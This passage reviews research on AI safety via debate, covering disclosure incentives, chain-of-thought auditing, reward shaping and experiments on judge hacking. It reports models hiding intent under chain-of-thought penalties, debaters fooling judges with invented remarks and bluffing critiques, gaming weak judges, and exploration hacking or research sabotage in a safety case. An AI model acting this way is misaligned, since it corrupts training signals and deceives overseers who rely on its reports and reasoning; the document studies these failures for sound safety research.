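The test catches most concealment but makes the arbitrator slightly less accurate. The defendant's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail, so they choose the harshest questioning whose results the arbitrator will still act on. At that point, a plaintiff who fails is as likely to be right as wrong, and ruling against all such plaintiffs creates as many mistakes as it corrects. The test therefore would not change the error rate if the evidence stayed the same. The error rate rises because both sides search less for evidence. The plaintiff is less likely to win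 with whatever they find, and the defendant can attack the plaintiff's honesty instead of looking for counter-evidence.

Fluet and Lanzi find that the damage is smaller if the plaintiff's own lawyer can ask further questions after a failed test. These questions help some plaintiffs who hid evidence, but they help enough honest ones that, for given evidence, the arbitrator makes fewer mistakes than with no test. The plaintiff still searches less than without cross-examination, so the overall effect depends on whether the benefit of fewer mistakes outweighs the harm of less searching. For debate, this suggests letting an accused debater answer before any penalty applies.

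### Keeping debaters willing to look for evidence

A debater can avoid a penalty for hiding evidence by not looking for any. Suppose the judge's confidence in Alice's answer is 0.50, and she can check a source that is equally likely to move it to 0.70 or 0.30. Suppose also that the judge draws no conclusion from silence. If Alice may hide a bad result, her expected score from checking is (0.70 + 0.50)/2 = 0.60. If a strict audit forces her to disclose whatever she finds, it is (0.70 + 0.30)/2 = 0.50, the same as if she doesn't check. Any effort or expense of searching, or any risk of a false accusation afterwards, then makes it better for her not to check, and the judge hears nothing from the source, whereas the judge at least hears the good results when she may hide the bad ones.

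American law accepts some withholding for a similar reason. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), one side of a lawsuit wanted written materials that the other side's lawyer had gathered in preparing the case, and the Supreme Court refused to order their disclosure. A party can get such materials only by showing that relevant facts remain hidden in the lawyer's file and that it needs those facts to prepare its own case. The Court feared, among other things, that lawyers who expected to hand over their notes would leave much of their thinking unwritten. A debate could similarly require debaters to disclose certain facts but not their preparatory reasoning.

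When one debater prefers not to check a source, debate relies mainly on the opponent wanting to check it. Bob gains 0.20 if the source favours him, so he has a reason to check it even if Alice doesn't. A single investigator rewarded for changing the judge's mind would have less reason to check sources. After finding a document in favour of Alaska, the investigator would lose reward by finding an equally strong one in favour of Bali, because the two would cancel out.

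Economists have studied how to pay for this kind of search. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) notes that Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) lets the decision maker commit in advance to payments that depend on the outcome, just as a debate's developers commit to its rewards. *Partisan Advocates*, which builds on that work, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. It also considers contracts that pay for the information an agent provides as well as for the decision. The bonus for each argument was a crude version of such a contract, and it failed because it rewarded statements even when they contained no information.

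Competition doesn't guarantee a thorough search, however. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* models experts who choose how much costly information to acquire and can then conceal it. When their rewards rise in proportion to the decision maker's belief, as under the probability reward, each expert searches less when the other searches more. Alice gains from finding good evidence partly because the judge would otherwise underrate her side. If Bob is likely to bring informative evidence, the judge will underrate her side less, so searching is worth less to her. The decision maker may even do better by consulting one biased expert than by consulting two opposing ones.

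### Auditing a debater's private reasoning

The easiest place to look for withheld arguments is a debater's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it speaks. An auditor could search this reasoning for arguments the debater didn't make in the debate, even if the judge and the opponent can't see it.

Penalising a debater for what appears in its chain of thought is risky. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when developers penalised models for "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. A debater that loses reward for writing down an argument and not using it can either disclose such arguments or stop writing them down. When disclosure would make it lose the debate, training is likely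 to teach it to stop writing them down, much as the Supreme Court expected lawyers to do.

OpenAI tries to keep chains of thought out of grading during reinforcement learning, but has not always succeeded. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders could read the chains of thought during some of OpenAI's training of recent models. These graders are language models that score transcripts, and their scores feed into the reward. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

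The reasoning may also become less informative without any such penalty. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control the content of their chains of thought. Stronger pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over the chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how much an observer can rely on the written reasoning, but Pachocki and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to monitor this way.

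They also describe the ability to monitor models as a core part of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A penalty that taught debaters not to write down their reasoning would therefore damage evidence that developers need for other purposes.

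Developers can still read the debaters' reasoning without attaching a reward to it. They could count how often debaters write down a relevant argument there but leave it out of the debate, and compare the counts across debate formats or judges. Repeatedly keeping whichever trained model seemed to withhold least would put some of the same pressure on the reasoning as a reward would.

### Spreading the reward over the turns

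A debater who gets one reward at the end of a long debate may have trouble learning which speech earned it. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards to guide learning, and in 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of it that leaves the best strategy unchanged. Each state of the game gets a number called its *potential*, and moving from state *s* to state *s*′ earns

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

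where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

In a debate, an obvious choice for the potential is the judge's current probability that Alice is right. With γ = 1, if Alice's argument moves that probability from 0.50 to 0.70, she earns +0.20. If Bob's reply then moves it to 0.40, she gets −0.30. Her rewards add up to −0.10, the net change in the judge's probability.

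The rule sets the potential to zero when the game ends. The verdict gives Alice a reward of 0.40, but the potential drops from 0.40 to zero and cancels it, so the last step adds nothing. Over the whole debate, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(start), or −0.50, whatever anyone says. Alice's expected totals become +0.14 for the sound argument, −0.04 for the misleading one and 0 for silence. Each is 0.50 lower than the original totals of 0.64, 0.46 and 0.50, so her choices stay the same.

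Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove the corresponding result for several players, each with their own potential. The original and shaped games have the same equilibria, even if the players' rewards don't add up to a constant. Devlin and Kudenko published this equivalence in 2011, while Lu and colleagues' paper was under review. Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a shaping reward that isn't potential-based may change the equilibria of some game.

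The bonus for each argument doesn't have this form. To give it that form, developers would have to take back the whole bonus at the end of the debate. This theorem therefore can't cover a payment for disclosure that changes what debaters do at equilibrium. Developers would have to show separately that the payment improves debaters' behaviour.

#### Losing the cost by crediting each turn alone

The guarantee holds only if training evaluates each speech by the sum of all the rewards that follow it. Suppose the training method instead credits Alice's speech only with the change that immediately follows it. Both arguments then earn +0.20. Bob's reply still lowers her total reward by 0.30, but the method counts none of that loss against the speech that made the reply possible, so she has the same incentive as under a full refund.

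Discounting can cause a milder version of this error. If the shaping rewards use γ = 1 but the learning method multiplies a reward one turn later by *g*, the misleading argument is worth

0.20 − 0.8 × 0.30*g*

which is positive when *g* is below about 0.83. At *g* = 0.95 it is −0.028, so Alice still withholds the argument, though with less to lose by stating it. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a study of training several agents together, used exactly this combination of 1.0 and 0.95 in most of its experiments. It acknowledges that the guarantee requires the two to match, but found little practical effect in its own setting.

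Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem in their three-turn debates by rewarding both Alice's opening solution and her rebuttal based on the final verdict. Their method also picks a random turn, holds everything before it fixed and samples several alternative speeches from that point. The verdict on each alternative already reflects any later replies.

#### Charging the cost at the moment of disclosure

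A different potential can place the loss of reward on the right speech. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that Ng and colleagues suggested using the value of each state as the potential, which is the total reward a player can expect from that state under best play. They found that this helped an agent learn to reach a series of goals in a simple grid world.

When Alice has the sound argument, her position is worth 0.64 before she speaks. If she states it, her position is still worth 0.64 until Bob replies, so she earns 0. If she says nothing, it falls to 0.50 and she earns −0.14. When she has only the misleading argument, her position is worth 0.50. Saying nothing earns her 0, and stating the argument earns her −0.04 before Bob replies. A debater who learned only from these immediate rewards would still learn to state the sound argument and withhold the misleading one. The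 total reward over the debate hasn't changed, so the developers have moved the loss to an earlier turn without counting it twice.

Nobody knows these values in advance, so developers would have to train a model to predict them from earlier debates, and its predictions would change as the debaters improved. According to *MARS-RA* (2026), which uses shaping to divide credit among cooperating agents, earlier work has shown that shaping preserves equilibria even when the potential changes during training. A poor prediction therefore does no harm at equilibrium, provided the method still adds up all the later rewards. It can slow learning, however, and *SAT-MARL* warns that shaping may improve or worsen performance.

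Measuring the judge's opinion after every turn has a similar noise problem. If the judge casts eight votes before Alice's argument and eight after it, with true probabilities of 0.50 and 0.70, the measured change has a standard deviation of about 0.24, which is larger than the true change of 0.20.

A bonus is justified in one case, when it gets a debater to try a sound argument she underestimates. If Alice wrongly puts Bob's chance of answering her sound argument at 70%, she expects 0.49 from it and never tries it. A bonus of 0.02 would be enough to change that. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes a method called PIES, which gradually reduces the shaping reward to zero during training. Used here, it would let Alice discover that the argument is worth 0.64 and then stop rewarding empty arguments. A debater who had learned to add empty arguments for the bonus would have to unlearn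 the habit.

### Changing the rules instead

A refund or a penalty changes the debaters' rewards but not the judge's verdict. Some rule changes can improve both the verdict and the debaters' incentives.

The simplest option is to give Alice a rebuttal, which helps only if true rebuttals are more convincing than false ones. With the judge who accepts 60% of bad replies, suppose her rebuttal exposes half of the bad replies that would have succeeded and never discredits a good one. The sound argument's value rises from 0.496 to 0.568 and the misleading one's only from 0.424 to 0.442, so she states the sound one alone. The reviewer's refund had much the same effect on her reward, but a rebuttal also leaves the judge better informed. If her rebuttal discredits half of the good replies as well, the sound argument is worth 0.598 and the misleading one 0.562, so she states both.

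Developers can also reduce how much an argument reveals to the opponent. If both debaters start with the same documents and search results, quoting them reveals little. Developers should do the searches for this shared pool themselves, because if everything a debater found were added automatically, Alice would again expect 0.50 whether or not she searched.

If a coin flip assigns the sides, debaters could list the relevant evidence before the flip. At that point Alice doesn't know which facts will help her, so she has no reason to hide particular ones. But she also has no strong reason to search hard, and the rule can't work in formats where she chooses her own answer.

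A neutral party could choose and ask the questions about what each side knows. Fluet and Lanzi mention a proposal for sexual assault hearings at American universities, under which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask the ones most likely to clarify the case. In a debate, this would stop Bob from asking Alice the same question ten times and showing the judge her worst answer. But the examiner would need to understand the subject well enough to choose the questions.

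Rules can encourage disclosure without mentioning it or rewarding each disclosed item. In the sensitivity protocol, for example, a fragile argument loses automatically, so Alice has to present more supporting evidence to win.

Finally, developers can require disclosure in a small random share of training debates. If they order Alice to state her sound argument in 50 of 1,000 debates, she will estimate Bob's true success rate of 20% with a standard error of about six percentage points. That is accurate enough to show her that the rate is well below two thirds, the level at which silence becomes the better choice. She decides for herself in the other 950 debates, and the reward stays the same in all 1,000.

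## Training debaters without teaching them to fool the judge

Developers can calculate which arguments a reward favours, but a model in training learns this only by trying arguments and seeing how the judge votes. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, the model will probably find it and learn to cause it. This is *judge hacking*, gaining reward by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. In debate, an opponent has a reason to expose such tricks, but its reward comes from the same judge, so it can learn tricks of its own.

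### One model in both roles

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported experiments at Google DeepMind in which debate reduced judge hacking. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout. In the two-turn version, the training program handles each problem as follows:

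1. It picks at random which turn to train, Alice's solution or Bob's critique.
2. If it picks the solution, the model writes several solutions, and Bob criticises each one once. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it.
3. The model reasons in private before every speech.
4. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes.
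5. If Bob exceeded his word limit, he loses some reward in proportion to the excess.
6. The program updates the model on the alternative speeches from step 2 and treats anything before them as fixed.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the model to convince the judge without an opponent, and also trained it directly on the correct answers. They measured accuracy on problems not used in training.

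| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% | Stays about level |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The two-point gain is less certain than the reported probability suggests. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Also, the debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, while the figure without an opponent pools three and the figure for true answers comes from one.

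The change in accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment. With debate, training past the peak reduced accuracy only slightly.

Slower learning may explain part of this. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice, so she had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Slower learning alone wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak, though. Training Alice without an opponent at the reduced learning rate would show how much of the stability comes from Bob.

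### Checking whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

Measuring only a judge's accuracy can miss hacking. Suppose 75 of Alice's 100 answers are right. One judge accepts all 75 and also accepts 20 of the 25 wrong ones. A second accepts 60 of the right answers and only 5 of the wrong ones. Both judges are 80% accurate, but the first usually accepts Alice's wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues therefore use the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 when the verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they are unrelated to it:

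MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. The first judge scores 0.40 and the second 0.54. The measure falls if Alice gets wrong answers accepted or if Bob gets right ones rejected.

Without an opponent, this correlation fell steadily as the reward rose, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the judge kept working through the solution step by step.

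In one published example of the hacking, Alice was given a problem about a boss who delivers nine letters during the day, in numbered order, putting each on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types from the top, and by lunch letter 8 is done. In how many orders might the secretary type the rest? Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, followed by whichever of the first seven letters remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. Alice's solution also contained invented remarks from Bob and the judge, including that Bob couldn't find any flaws, although there was no Bob in this run. The judge accepted her answer.

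Tricks like this work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method may solve only a few. Kenton and colleagues think this also explains why the model earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones when they trained it on true answers, but showed a much smaller difference when they trained it on the judge's votes. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model to fool it on many others.

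They also tried to help the judge without adding an opponent. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. A stronger judge may not solve the problem either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), only the models trained with judges that reason before deciding received high marks from a separate, more trusted judge. But they earned these marks by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also scored well on a common benchmark that uses a model as judge.

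### Whether the two debaters settled down

In self-play, a steady win rate may mean that neither debater is learning or that both are improving equally fast. Kenton and colleagues distinguished these by having debaters from different stages of training play each other. Later versions of Alice won more often against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After those points, neither showed consistent progress, and there was no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. But these matches compared versions only 5% of the training run apart, so they could easily miss a slow cycle.

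Bob may have stopped improving because the judge was hard to convince. The runs that rewarded him using true labels had pointed to the same difficulty.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, its verdicts stayed closest to the truth if Alice could rebut Bob, less close with only a critique, and least close with no opponent. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, she was nearly as accurate under the weak judge as she was under the normal judge with only a critique. The weak judge's correlation with the truth started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

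### How critics came to win almost every debate

Debate reduced hacking only after Kenton and colleagues limited what Bob could write. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers now think training by debate probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

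Kenton and colleagues attribute Bob's advantage to speaking second. He can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will stand up to any critique he might choose. In the two-turn version she also can't reply, so disclosure puts her at a large disadvantage.

Limiting Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words gave similar results for Alice's accuracy. His private reasoning had no limit. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the debate. Even with a limit, he sometimes wrote in capitals and told the judge that it must reject a solution because of some catastrophic flaw. He also objected to harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority.

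A hundred words can be enough when one fact settles the matter. In another published debate, Alice had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers and answered about 15.86. Bob replied that she had relied on a value at which her cubic equation has only one real root, although the problem requires three positive roots. He was right, and the true minimum is about 15.97. If the mistake had been spread over several steps, or if Bob had needed to explain an unfamiliar theorem first, he might have had to leave out the explanation the judge needed to stay within the limit. A word limit restricts useful disclosure as well as padding. Kenton and colleagues consider finding less restrictive ways to balance the game an important next step.

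They worry less about Bob's dishonesty than about his effect on the judge. After training, developers keep only Alice's first response, so in this view Bob may lie as long as his attacks improve her solutions. But Alice and Bob share one set of weights. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards partly because a model rewarded for bad behaviour in one task may behave badly elsewhere. Rewarding Bob's bluffs could therefore make Alice behave badly too. Separate weights might reduce this risk, but would double the memory needed to store the model.

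### When solutions improve and verdicts get worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on mathematics, in which a Qwen3-30B model played both debaters and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The solutions became more accurate during training, and improved more with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and withhold its attack until the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The main comparison used only one run of each version, so the differences between them could be partly due to chance.

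Solutions were able to improve while verdicts got worse because what Alice learns depends on how much more reward she gets for a right solution than for a wrong one. The judge can be wrong most of the time without removing that difference. The table shows three invented critics, assuming that three quarters of Alice's solutions are right.

| Critic | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's gain from being right | Judge's accuracy |
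|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 78% |
| Harsh | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 53% |
| Nearly unbeatable | 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 26% |

The harsh critic makes the judge much less accurate but leaves Alice with the same incentive to be right. Against the nearly unbeatable critic, Alice loses all eight votes in about 85% of debates even when she is right, so she has almost nothing to learn from. The Qwen critic's effect seems to have been closer to the harsh critic's, and the effect of Bob without a word limit may have been closer to the nearly unbeatable critic's.

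Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the tasks. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why its developers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Kenton and colleagues' model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

The judge is probably at least as important. Flash Lite, the judge, could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself, so it could often check Bob's claims. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Bob started bluffing, much as the Qwen critic had. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise found that debate helped only if the critic knew more than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims.

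The word limit is the third candidate, and the evidence for it is more direct. When Kenton and colleagues removed the limit, their critic hacked the judge, with the same kind of task and model. The critic speaking last can't explain the difference, because Bob also spoke last in their main experiment.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute called *best-of-N selection*, in which researchers sample many responses from a model and favour those the judge scores highest, without changing the model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. A Qwen model then judged each debate with a single word, yes or no, and the researchers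 used the probability of a yes as the score.

They could then adjust how strongly each side optimised, without generating anything new. If someone draws *n* responses at random from a pool of *N*, with replacement, and keeps the best, the chance of ending up with the response ranked *k*th from the bottom is

(*k*/*N*)*ⁿ* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)*ⁿ*

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the top-scoring solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. The same formula applies to critiques, but with the ranking reversed, so Bob favours those that hurt Alice most.

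Selecting solutions to programming problems by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. On the proofs, giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked better than debate.

Selecting better critiques, however, made no clear difference. Ordinary critiques from a model not optimised to win were enough on most questions. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while using the same number of samples to find the most damaging critique usually added little. This suggests much of the benefit came from making the score less noisy, and little from competition between the debaters. But the main experiments covered only 28 questions and used a method that becomes noisy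 when selection is strong, so they could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

This appears to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a fixed critic worked no better than having no opponent, and sometimes worse. The results may differ because best-of-N selection treats each question separately. It can find a solution that happens to fool the judge, but it can't carry a trick from one question to the next. A model in training can, so it may learn to exploit a fixed critic's weakness across questions. Arcadia Alignment lists being unable to study this kind of learning as a limitation. Sonnet also worked without private reasoning, so its critiques often listed several mistaken objections before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

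Even a winning critique could contain an error. One programming problem asked for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree, and Alice's program used an incorrect formula. A strong critique used a tree with a centre and two leaves as a counterexample, giving 4 as the right answer and 6 as the formula's result. The judge's probability that her program was right fell to zero, whereas a weaker critique had left it at 0.59. The verdict was correct, but the true average is 5, because the walk reaches one leaf in a single step and then takes four more on average to reach the other. A judge that accepts a wrong figure like this one might also accept one that supports a wrong conclusion.

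### An earlier experiment in which refutation hardly mattered

Whether debaters need to answer each other was already a question in 2024. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. One copy defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Each wrote an opening speech and then a reply, and both wrote at the same time. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned. The original version was overconfident and had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

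They first trained the model to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then used a modified form of direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses. Here the responses were two speeches for the same side, with estimates *r*₀ and *r*₁ of the judge's final confidence. The model learned to prefer the first speech with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₀ − *r*₁)))

Alice's risky argument lowered her expected reward from 0.80 to 0.765, so the training target is for her to prefer leaving it out 56% of the time. If it had lowered her expected reward by 0.30, the target would be 89%. Training therefore pushes a debater only weakly towards withholding an argument when disclosing it lowers the expected reward only slightly. The researchers trained debaters this way in two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches.

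On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only by imitation. Training consultants produced no such gain. To find out why debate helped, the researchers compared it with consultancies that gave the judge different amounts of information.

| What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who defends the right answer half the time | 68% |
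| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from seeing a case for both answers. Letting the debaters read and answer each other added at most two points, and debates with only one speech per side were just as accurate. Weak replies may therefore explain why disclosing arguments hurt debaters only slightly in these debates, since a debater has little reason to hide an argument its opponent can't use well.

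After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer and repeated themselves more. The debaters' win rates were also almost the same with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants). This suggests that the debaters learned to present evidence that was also useful to another judge, while the consultants learned habits that suited one particular judge.

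These debaters had assigned sides, so the experiment tested whether the judge could find the right answer. Kenton and colleagues measured whether training made a model more likely to give the right answer itself, which this experiment couldn't measure.

### What would have to hold for a trained debater to be honest

A higher score on mathematics problems doesn't establish that a model is honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. It was written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its example is an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The developer would need to defend four claims.

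1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

The first claim fails if a model avoids trying some strategy that would earn more reward, which Buhl and colleagues call *exploration hacking*. For example, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. Changing the reward for disclosure wouldn't fix this, because training can only reinforce arguments that the model sometimes makes. A developer therefore needs evidence that the model isn't missing out on much reward, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get this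 evidence reliably.

One of their suggestions is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on Bob to hold back. Kenton and colleagues' matches between debaters from different stages of training are a weaker version of this test, because they didn't train Bob specifically against a frozen Alice. Another suggestion is to use best-of-N selection on a trusted model to estimate how much reward a debater could still gain by exploring. Arcadia Alignment's method could supply such estimates, although Arcadia hasn't used them to look for deliberate underperformance.

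Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she reached about her usual peak accuracy with or without an opponent. They call this a relatively mild test. A model following a prompt presumably still gives some right answers for training to reinforce, whereas a model that hides a strategy might never show it, leaving training nothing to reinforce.

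The second claim depends on the rules of the debate. Buhl and colleagues require that honesty be the best strategy for both debaters, that models with realistic computing power can find it, and that neither debater can win with obfuscated arguments. They also assume that human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. The experiments so far support only part of this. Alice's answers improved, but Bob was still bluffing after her accuracy had levelled off, so honesty was evidently not the best strategy training had found for him. Alice's accuracy also doesn't directly measure her honesty, since a wrong answer may only mean the problem was too hard for her. Although competition problems can have long solutions, none of these experiments was designed to test whether a debater would learn to produce obfuscated arguments.

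Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, in which Bob gives probabilities instead of looking for a flaw. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe what they call the first full trial of this method with reinforcement learning and language models. They used long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they still describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives. A proof that honesty is rewarded at equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training will reach that equilibrium.

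The third and fourth claims concern what happens after initial training. Buhl and colleagues want training to continue during use because a model may stop playing its best strategy on new kinds of questions. They also limit use to settings where the harm from any one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next update, is small compared with what is at stake. In their example, one copy only answers questions and can't run code, while another does research in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developers reset after each period of work. Kenton and colleagues' validation problems came from the same source as their training problems, so the 74.7% doesn't show how the model would do on the unfamiliar questions that continued training is meant to handle.

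## Testing whether a debate helps its judge

Researchers often test debate without training the debaters. They have existing models debate questions with known answers and check whether the judge decides more accurately than it would without the debate. These tests can't show what debaters would learn from the judge's verdicts, which the agent score difference comes closer to measuring. But a debate that doesn't help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones probably won't produce a better reward either.

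### What to compare

The judge should decide the same questions under at least three conditions: alone, after a consultancy and after a debate. The verdicts it reaches alone show how well it does without help. The consultancy shows how much it gains from hearing one capable model argue, so that researchers don't credit that gain to the presence of an opponent in the debate.

Researchers also need to count false acceptances and false rejections separately. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had Claude Opus 4.6 solve visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether each solution was right. The table gives the judge's mistakes as shares of all its verdicts.

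| What the judge sees | All mistakes | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 37.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| The solution and its author's defence (consultancy) | 30.3% | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| A debate | 19.3% | 18.5% | 0.8% |

Consultancy raised this judge's overall accuracy. But about 40% of the solutions were wrong, and the share of these that the judge accepted rose from about 40% to 70% after it heard the defence. With debate, the judge accepted only slightly more wrong solutions than it did alone, so debate's whole advantage came from rejecting fewer right ones.

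The test also depends on a correct answer key, and a faulty one can hurt debate's results more than those of other methods. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 programming tasks, and found at least one problem in 646 of them. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the benchmark's check accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the benchmark counted this as the judge's mistake. In their earlier experiments on the uncorrected tasks, the judge's false acceptance rate was 90% with debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. They traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty checks.

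### Judges who can't see the evidence

Since the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, some of the most encouraging results have come from reading comprehension, with judges who could not read the text. Michael and colleagues used difficult questions from QuALITY that everyone with unlimited time answered correctly, but that most readers given only 45 seconds with the story got wrong. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were more accurate after debates between people than after consultancies. The *p*-value was 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through data collection.

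In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with models as debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could use verified quotations.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
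|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% |

The dataset's creators measured the last figure on a broader set of hard questions, so the best score people can achieve is probably higher.

To compare formats, Khan and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between an uninformed judge and a fully informed one each format closes:

(accuracy with the format − accuracy with the question only) / (accuracy with the full text − accuracy with the question only)

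For the model judges, debate closed about 60% of the gap. The figures in the table imply only about 13% for consultancy.

They also varied how persuasive the debaters were, by changing the model or the number of versions of each argument it could choose from. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. In debates, being more persuasive helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

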